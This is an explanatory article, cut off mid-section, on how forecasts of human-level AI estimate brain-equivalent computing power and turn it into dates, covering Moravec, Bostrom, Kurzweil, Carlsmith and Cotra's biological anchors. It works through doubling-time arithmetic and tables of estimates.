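# Measuring intelligence in AI forecasts: computing power, human-level thresholds and the dates they yield

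## What must a forecast of human-level AI measure?

A forecast of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) estimates when machines will match people at mental work. In many of the best-known forecasts, the forecaster picks a measure of machines, estimates the value a human-level machine would need, and extends the past trend to that value. From the 1970s to the 1990s the measure was usually computer speed. Since then forecasters have also used the amount of computing that goes into training AI systems, scores on tests, indices that combine many tests, and the length of the tasks a machine can complete. Their dates differ by decades, partly because they use different measures.

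A forecast of this type has five parts: a target, a quantity that tracks progress towards it, the present level of that quantity, its growth rate, and an assumption that links the quantity to intelligence. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is a simple example. The target was a machine that could match the general intellectual performance of the human brain and cost about $1,000. The quantity was the computer speed that this money could buy, in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS. Desktop machines then ran at about 100 MIPS, and speed was doubling roughly once a year, which gave a date in the 2020s. The linking assumption was that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to its researchers.

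The present level of computing power is often hard to establish. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether the pace of AI depends on the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one that any researcher can get. The answer mattered a great deal because the largest supercomputers of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS. Today, secrecy makes the present level hard to establish. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public record on 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed (their developers keep the model private). Costa found no estimate of the computing used in training for 19 of those 27, including every closed system in the sample from 2026.

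### Units of computing power

An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. MIPS is a loose unit because chips differ in how much each instruction does. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the peer commentary, complained that the figure depends heavily on the test program and the chip design. He offered no better measure, though, and thought the problem would matter little in estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten. Moravec replied that the standard test suites usually agreed to within a factor of two.

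People who work on AI now measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in something like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits. The EU AI Act's legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also covers assigning a value to such a number. Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP figure for a brain is a rough translation, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out.

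FLOP measures an amount of computing work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures its speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls the first a stock and the second a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s, a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds.

Forecasters need both units because an AI model uses computing at two stages. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make the model, as its developers adjust its internal numbers to fit data. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it answers or acts. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the report on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The petaFLOP/s machine would need more than 3,000 years for a run of that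 size. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is a speed, so it describes the computing needed to run a mind but not the total needed to train one. He did anticipate the difference, expecting factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots and then copy the results into each machine.

### Exponential growth

Computing power has grown exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in equal periods. Such growth is easiest to state as a doubling time. Anything that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and about a millionfold in twenty.

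On an ordinary chart, a series like this looks almost flat for years and then climbs steeply. A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis by ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Every doubling adds the same height, and since the doublings come at equal intervals, the points fall on a straight line. If a quantity starts at X₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is X = X₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms gives log X = log X₀ + t × (log 2)/T, a straight line in t with a steeper slope for a shorter doubling time.

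A bend in the line means the doubling time is changing. Moravec's chart of the computing power that $1,000 bought from 1900 to 1997 bends upward. Power grew about a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, or ten doublings of four years each, and about a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, or twenty doublings of two years each. By the late 1990s, Moravec put the doubling time at 12 months.

This trend is usually called Moore's law, although the original claim was narrower. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Many people quote 18 months instead. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) complained about this vagueness and proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. That version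 is more useful for forecasting because AI builders care more about how much computing power their budget will buy than about the size of the transistors.

Developers are also spending more on computing power. The training compute of notable AI models has doubled roughly every six months, according to an Epoch AI analysis that Costa cites. That is much faster than Moore's law, because developers have been buying more chips as well as better ones.

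A forecast must also measure algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a developer reach the same performance with less computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the gain at about 3.2-fold a year, a doubling time of seven months. The figure comes from the falling price of running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. It is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 6.75-fold a year, or from a doubling every 19 months to one in under five. Forecasters often multiply physical computing by the gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute. If physical computing grew fourfold a year and efficiency 3.2-fold, effective compute would grow about thirteenfold, with a range from sixfold to 27-fold across that interval.

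### From a growth rate to a date

Call the present level L, the threshold K and the doubling time T. After n doublings the level is L × 2ⁿ. It reaches the threshold when L × 2ⁿ = K, which means that n = log₂(K ÷ L). (The base-2 logarithm of a ratio is just the number of doublings it takes to get from one number to the other.) Each doubling takes T, so:

date = today + T × log₂(K ÷ L)

In Moravec's case, K ÷ L is 100 million MIPS divided by 100 MIPS, or one million, which takes about 20 doublings (log₂ of a million) to reach. Counting from 1998, 20 doublings end in 2018 if each takes 12 months and in 2028 if each takes 18.

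Bostrom did the same calculation but took the world's fastest supercomputer as the present level, at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second in December 1997. His low threshold was Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, and his high one was 10¹⁷. Reaching the low threshold takes six doublings, which gives 2004 or 2007 depending on the doubling time (Bostrom wrote 2004 to 2008). Reaching the high threshold takes sixteen, which gives about 2014 or 2022. Bostrom's own dates for it, 2015 and 2024, are slightly later than the formula gives. Moravec's figures and Bostrom's low case use the same brain estimate and range of growth rates, but their dates are 14 to 21 years apart, entirely because they differ on Hanson's question of whose computer counts.

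If the true threshold is k times higher than the forecaster's estimate K, the number of doublings needed from the present level L rises by log₂ k, since log₂(kK ÷ L) = log₂ k + log₂(K ÷ L). With a doubling time of T, the date moves later by T × log₂ k. This delay doesn't depend on L, so it is the same whether the threshold is near or far. Bostrom remarked that raising the high estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold would add only three to five years. This matches the formula, since a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings at 12 or 18 months each.

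| Threshold too low by a factor of | Delay at a 24-month doubling time | At 18 months | At 12 months | At 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.6 years | 5.0 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 13.3 years | 10.0 years | 6.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 | 19.9 years | 14.9 years | 10.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 10,000 | 26.6 years | 19.9 years | 13.3 years | 7.8 years |

If a forecast sets the computing threshold for human-level AI 10,000 times too low, its date will be about 20 years too early if computing power doubles every 18 months, and under eight years too early if it doubles every seven months. These errors are small relative to the mistake in the threshold, which explains how anyone could take a brain-based date seriously when estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of a thousand. But the errors stay this small only if growth continues at the same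 rate through the thirteen extra doublings.

An error in the doubling time, T, matters more than one in the threshold, because the wait is T multiplied by the number of doublings needed. With sixteen doublings to go, changing T from 12 to 18 months moved Bostrom's date by eight years. At a 12-month doubling time, the threshold would have to be wrong by a factor of 250 to move the date that far. The formula also treats T as constant, which neither Moravec nor Bostrom fully believed. Moravec saw hints in his chart that doubling times would shrink further, and Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

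### Where the threshold comes from

Forecasters have set the threshold by the brain's hardware, by human performance, or by an effect on the world.

Forecasters can estimate how much computing a brain does and predict when a computer will do as much. This method is attractive because they can use it long before any machine comes close. But computers may match the brain's computing power without reaching human-level intelligence at the same time. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, passing Bostrom's low threshold on schedule. In a postscript that October, Bostrom reported that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

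A forecaster who uses a threshold of human performance chooses some tasks, measures how well people do them, and estimates when machines will do as well, regardless of what is inside the machines. The forecast therefore depends on which tasks and which people the forecaster chooses.

The remaining approach defines the target by its consequences. Transformative AI, for example, is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used both a performance threshold and a threshold based on effects. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation. His date for the "singularity", around 2045, seems to rest largely on a hardware trend and a guess at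 how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

The gap can be much wider than Kurzweil's sixteen years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it spreads into products and when it measurably affects society. The report cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a forecaster would have to get the threshold wrong by a factor of about 70 trillion to move a date by those 69 years. Disputes over the brain's computing power involve far smaller factors, so the wording of a survey's target deserves at least as much attention as the date.

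### From the quantity to intelligence

The linking assumption is the hardest part to check, and the formula gives a date even if the assumption is false. *Robot Predictions Evolution* reports that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Hanson objected to Moravec that the fields that had kept pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, were ones that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. In the fields they preferred, they thought the limit was their programs' knowledge, which faster chips do not increase.

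Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone handed a few researchers an enormous computer overnight, but maintained that computing power limited the rate of progress under the conditions of 1998. He calculated that if all the money went to ten researchers, each with a hundred times the computing power, they would have enough for human-level AI about six years sooner, but he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that a complete model would need a production function, which gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of computers and researchers. That seems right, and it means that a forecast based on hardware alone assumes that the supply of ideas will always keep up with the hardware.

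Later forecasters have mostly tried to shorten the link by measuring something closer to intelligence.

- Comparisons with the brain, the oldest family, set a computer's speed against an estimate of how much computing a brain does.
- Forecasts from training compute rely on observed relations between the computing that goes into a model and how well the model performs.
- Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, record performance directly, and people can sit the same test.
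- Measures of general intelligence try to capture ability apart from any particular exam or job.
- Composite indices fit a single score to results on many benchmarks, so that a trend can continue after one test has become too easy.
- Time horizons give the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Measures closer to performance have problems that a count of operations doesn't. A benchmark score depends on the model, the version of the test, the instructions given, the computing the model may use and the method of marking. Ten points near the bottom of a scale may not represent the same gain in ability as ten near the top. The newer measures are also hard to link to the older ones. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon measured by the research organisation METR.

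## How much computing power equals a human brain?

A brain doesn't perform instructions or FLOP that anyone could count, so Moravec started with a part of the nervous system whose job computer programs could already do. He took the computing power those programs used and scaled it up to the size of the whole brain.

### Moravec's retina

The piece he picked was the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells feed several further kinds of neuron, ending with about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness across the patch or over time. Moravec treated each signal as the detection of an edge or a movement, and calculated as follows:

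1. The retina makes a million detections per image.
2. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions per detection, so one image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

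The first three steps leave things out. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) notes that neuroscientists have found that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames, but they still notice flicker at up to about 50 a second.

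The fourth step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is shakier. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. He later switched to volume because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to be compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith tried mass, volume, neurons, synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) and energy use. The scaling factors range from 1,000 for neurons to a million for synapses, so Moravec's billion instructions for the retina become between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The retina's volume is also uncertain, and one larger estimate, 0.4 cubic centimetres, makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large as the retina.

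Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain the close match. This is weak support because nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain were worth 10¹⁷ instructions a second, an efficiency of about one in thirty thousand would also explain the match, and chess is a strange enough task for that to be plausible. The match does count against figures far below 3 million MIPS, provided that Deep Blue's method of searching through huge numbers of moves wasn't very wasteful.

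### The view that computers were already fast enough

Moravec's first estimate, from the early 1970s, was about 10¹² operations a second. He estimated the number of switching operations in the brain and compared them with the switching in computer circuits. AI researchers then had computers that ran about a million instructions a second (1 MIPS), a million times slower, so people found the figure horribly pessimistic. McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins more than faster computers.

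For decades the two sides had little evidence. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that budgets for AI machines fell about as fast as the price of computing, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. A typical AI program therefore ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and few researchers could test what a thousand times more computing power would do.

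McCarthy's position is also compatible with almost any estimate of the brain's computing power. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a clever enough program might do the same work with a tiny fraction of that.

### Counting signals between neurons

A more common method is to count the signals that pass through synapses. The forecaster multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, the firing rate, and the operations per signal. Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true value could hardly be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together just to produce a signal that is detectable above the noise.

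Kurzweil used the same method. In a 1999 book that Carlsmith quotes, he assumed 10¹⁴ connections, each performing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. In 2005 he gave an upper figure of 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular personality, allowing about 1,000 calculations per signal. He also applied Moravec's approach to other parts of the brain, and got 10¹⁴ from a model of how people locate sounds and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum.

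The firing rates in the early estimates are almost certainly too high. Each spike (the electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires) uses energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Lennie (2003), whose work Carlsmith relies on here, calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses. He put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second. At one spike a second, Bostrom's product falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, which removes most of the difference between his estimate and Moravec's.

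### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith wrote the fullest study of the question for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked what speed would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to estimating the bricks needed for a bridge by studying an existing bridge. If the existing bridge has 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough, but someone may know how to build one with far fewer.

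Carlsmith's main method, which he calls mechanistic, starts from the synapse count but assumes lower firing rates. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, together they receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One FLOP covers the simplest model, in which a signal adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The rest allows for complications, such as the way a signal's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. He thinks that learning, and the processes that determine whether each neuron fires, would fit in the same range. He argues that the rest of the cell's chemistry can affect behaviour only by changing the signals a cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can omit it.

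Carlsmith updated Moravec's functional method using artificial neural networks. Two research groups had trained networks to predict when individual retinal ganglion cells fire. If those networks could cover the whole retina, they would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because the networks may be much larger than the task requires, and because an image-recognition network that takes larger images needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten a second.

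Carlsmith used that same image-recognition network for an estimate based on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. The middle case in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), his summary of the study, assumes that the network would need 100 times more computing, or 10¹² FLOP/s, to recognise images as well as people do. It also assumes that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, and that the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Image recognition then takes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and other choices give answers between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

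The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature). The brain's 20 watts could therefore power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, and as many FLOP if each FLOP erased only one bit. With 8-bit arithmetic, the maximum falls to about 10²¹ FLOP per second. This isn't a strict upper bound on what a computer would need, because the brain's operations needn't resemble FLOP and, in theory, a machine can compute with very few erasures. But several of the experts were confident that the brain operates far below the limit.

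Carlsmith's fourth method looks at communication, and he left most of the work on it to others. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, had already done the main calculation in *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015). TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is a supercomputer benchmark. It measures how fast a machine can move information around as it searches a huge random network of points by following the links (edges) between them. A spike crossing a synapse is a little like following a link. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain manages 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴, near the bottom of that range.

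*Brain performance in FLOPS*, by AI Impacts, converts this to computing speed using the ratio found in eight supercomputers, roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and gets 0.9 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Its spike count is close to Carlsmith's, so only the ratio is independent of his estimate, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio would hold for a brain. A rougher comparison by the researcher Paul Christiano gives a lower figure. He judged that the brain's capacity to move information is no better than that of a single V100, a chip widely used for AI, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

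Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are his personal probabilities, and he warns that there is no consensus in neuroscience. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him lean towards low figures.

The table treats an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP as equivalent. This is crude, but it matters little compared with the other uncertainties. The last column gives the cost of hardware for each speed in 2020, when a V100 delivered up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000.

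| Estimate | Basis | FLOP/s | Cost at 2020 chip prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations | 10¹² | $100 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | $1,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | $10,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses at 100 signals a second | 10¹⁷ | $10 million |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapses at 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $2 million |
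| Kurzweil, 2005, upper figure | About 1,000 calculations per signal | 10¹⁹ | $1 billion |
| AI Impacts | Traversed edges, converted | 0.9–34 × 10¹⁶ | $0.9–34 million |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | Synapses at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | $1,000–10 million |
| Carlsmith, functional | Visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ | $1,000–30 million |
| Carlsmith, functional | Networks that predict retinal firing | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ | $1 million–10 billion |
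| Carlsmith, limit | Energy needed to erase bits | 7 × 10²¹ | $700 billion |
| Carlsmith, overall | Probably enough for any task | 10¹⁵ | $100,000 |

### Why the figures differ so much

Estimates differ mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's detail matters. Carlsmith compared the computing power needed to model all 10¹¹ neurons in different ways. The simple units used in today's artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for how the flow of charged particles makes a neuron fire, would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One group trained a deep network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron. Running a copy of that network for every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and running the detailed model itself for every neuron might take 10²⁴.

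Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) also had to choose a level of detail when they planned how to emulate a particular human brain. Participants at their workshop found three levels most plausible, for which AI Impacts lists 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (spiking neurons), 10²² (the electrical behaviour within cells) and 10²⁵ (the cells' metabolism). Emulating individual molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. These figures are for a harder task than Carlsmith's, since a machine could do all of a person's work without copying anyone's brain.

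One way to settle how much detail is enough would be to simulate a small nervous system and simplify it until it stopped working. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, however, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Until someone does, the choice of detail depends heavily on where each expert puts the burden of proof. Some assume simple models are adequate until shown otherwise, while others start from the full complexity of the cell.

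Estimates also differ because counting the operations inside a system can greatly overstate the computing power needed to do its work. Carlsmith uses the V100 chip as an example. It has about 20 billion transistors and ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real capacity of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Estimates based on counting synapses and spikes could be too high for the same reason. They could also be too low if neurons do important work that simple models omit, but Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger. That seems reasonable only if simple models capture what neurons contribute, which is disputed.

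A computer simulating a brain needs memory as well as speed. Moravec assumed that each of 10¹⁴ synapses stores about one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. He noted that this gives one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers. Bostrom argued that speed would be the bottleneck, since a synapse holding about one byte handles 100 signals a second. At realistic firing rates of one signal a second or fewer, the simulation must store at least as many bytes as it processes signals each second, so by the same argument memory would be the bottleneck. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

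Moving data can limit a computer as much as processing speed does, because processors sit idle when data doesn't reach them in time. AI Impacts suspects that communication limits both large machines and brains more than arithmetic does. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep every processor busy, so a machine rated at the right FLOP/s may still fall well short of a brain if it lacks either.

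### What the spread does to the date

The published estimates that AI Impacts collected run from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. By the date formula, that range spans 53 doublings, or 80 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. Carlsmith's mechanistic range spans 13 doublings, or 20 years. The speed he thinks is almost certainly enough is 20 doublings, or 30 years, beyond the speed he thinks is probably enough.

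An article from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, uses a forecast made in 2007 to show how the choice of threshold changes the predicted date. The forecast used 10¹⁶ operations a second as Kurzweil's threshold and 10¹³·⁵ as Moravec's, an average of his two later figures. A third threshold, 10¹¹, was the speed of a top-end PC and represented the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that existing computers were adequate. Assuming that speed at a given price rose by 2.5 powers of ten a decade, computers would reach Kurzweil's threshold in the late 2020s and Moravec's around 2020, while PCs had already met Minsky's. Two years later the author conceded that graphics chips had upset the forecast. A card costing about $500 delivered a couple of trillion operations a second, so a hobbyist could afford a Moravec-level machine about a decade earlier than predicted.

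The date also depends on the price limit. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) sets the limit at $2.6 million, the cost of a person earning $100 an hour over three years. Moravec's limit of $1,000 is 2,600 times lower, which adds 17 years at an 18-month doubling time. AI Impacts combined its own brain estimate with a range of hardware prices and growth rates, and got dates from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. Using a much broader set of brain estimates widened the range to between 31 years in the past and 99 years in the future. AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that hardware had already reached the human level by 2017.

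### What the hardware delivers

By 2020 the fastest machines had passed most of these thresholds. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above Carlsmith's entire mechanistic range and Bostrom's high figure. A single V100 GPU matched Moravec's figure.

Computing has since become cheaper. If the computing speed a dollar buys has grown by 16% to 78% a year, the range AI Impacts used, then $10,000 buys AI chips with a combined speed of 2.4 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2026, and every price in the table falls by a factor of 2.4 to 32. Moravec's 10¹⁴ then costs about $300 to $4,000, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ costs $3,000 to $41,000, and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ costs $300,000 to $4 million. The energy limit would still cost at least $20 billion. These prices are extrapolations and cover only the chips, not the memory, networking and electricity that a working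 system needs.

By the estimates Carlsmith finds most plausible, a small company, and perhaps a keen individual, can now afford hardware fast enough to run a program as capable as a brain. They would still need the program, and training one can take far more computation than running it. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it used to label a picture.

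## How do forecasts turn brain-sized computing into a date?

To build a program as capable as a brain, developers would probably have to train a neural network, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, over a huge number of attempts at a task. Carlsmith noted in his work for Open Philanthropy that training turns computing and data into software that people wouldn't know how to code directly. A forecast that includes the computing needed for training therefore accounts for some of the difficulty of creating the software, which Moravec's forecasts left out.

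The Fugaku supercomputer was probably fast enough to run such a program in 2020, but training the program on Fugaku would have taken about 800,000 years, based on one of the lower estimates of the computation required, 10³¹ FLOP.

That estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the fullest attempt to turn brain-sized computing into a date. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. "Transformative" here means raising the economic growth rate tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. The model would have to take over a wide range of jobs or speed up research more than tenfold. Cotra thought many AI systems working together were a more likely route, but she focused on a single model because the cost of one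 training run is easier to estimate.

Cotra estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods, as a probability distribution. She then projected how much computing a developer could buy in each later year, allowing for better methods. The probability that a developer could afford the training by a given year is the share of the distribution that falls within the amount projected for that year.

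### A lifetime and an evolutionary history

Cotra called her estimates of training compute "anchors" because each starts from a biological quantity. For the lifetime anchor, she treated childhood as the brain's training. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI models need much more experience than people do. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also inherit useful knowledge that a new network lacks.

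Cotra then ruled out the lowest values. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train, so if that much computing were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. This moved the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. She still gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, since it implied that the whole industry was overlooking an enormous and fairly cheap opportunity.

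At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computing done by every animal brain in history:

1. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. About 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any moment, and each performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The worms stand in for all animals because there are so many of them. Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' total, and for most of history there were far fewer people. Cotra thought that training would very likely take less computing than evolution did, because AI had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computing than one second of evolution. She therefore gave this anchor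 a weight of 10%.

The evolutionary estimate counts the computation done by animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that re-running evolution would require both, since what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses. A program that learns Go, for example, has to keep track of the board as well as run the player. Sempere didn't know how detailed the simulated environment would need to be. One like the video game Minecraft would add almost nothing to the total, while a planet with a realistic atmosphere might add a great deal.

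Other estimates of the total vary widely. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists 10⁴⁵ FLOP for one way of simulating the whole Earth and 10⁶⁰ for simulating every molecule. A commenter on the forum copy of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* calculated that adding a graphics card for every worm would multiply the total by about ten million. The commenter thought a card for every human-sized creature was more realistic, which would increase the total by only about 50%.

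Cotra also made no deduction for the computation a laboratory could save by using smaller populations than nature did and testing more directly for intelligence. She meant this to roughly offset computation she had left out, such as simulating the DNA of very simple animals. Sempere's objection barely changes her median date because the evolution anchor has so little weight. It matters more to anyone who uses evolution to set an upper limit on the computation training could require.

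### Training a brain-sized network

Cotra gave a combined weight of 65% to three anchors that combine the brain's speed with the way neural networks learn. For these, she assumed a model that does 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for AI being less efficient.

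The allowance rested partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This is a weakness because Cotra counted algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards, and there is no good reason to start in that year if the allowance isn't specific to the methods of 2020.

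The training computation is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of trials the model needs. Cotra's central estimate, which drew on the behaviour of existing models, puts K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon might be a second for a model that predicts the next word, and years for one that learns to run a company.

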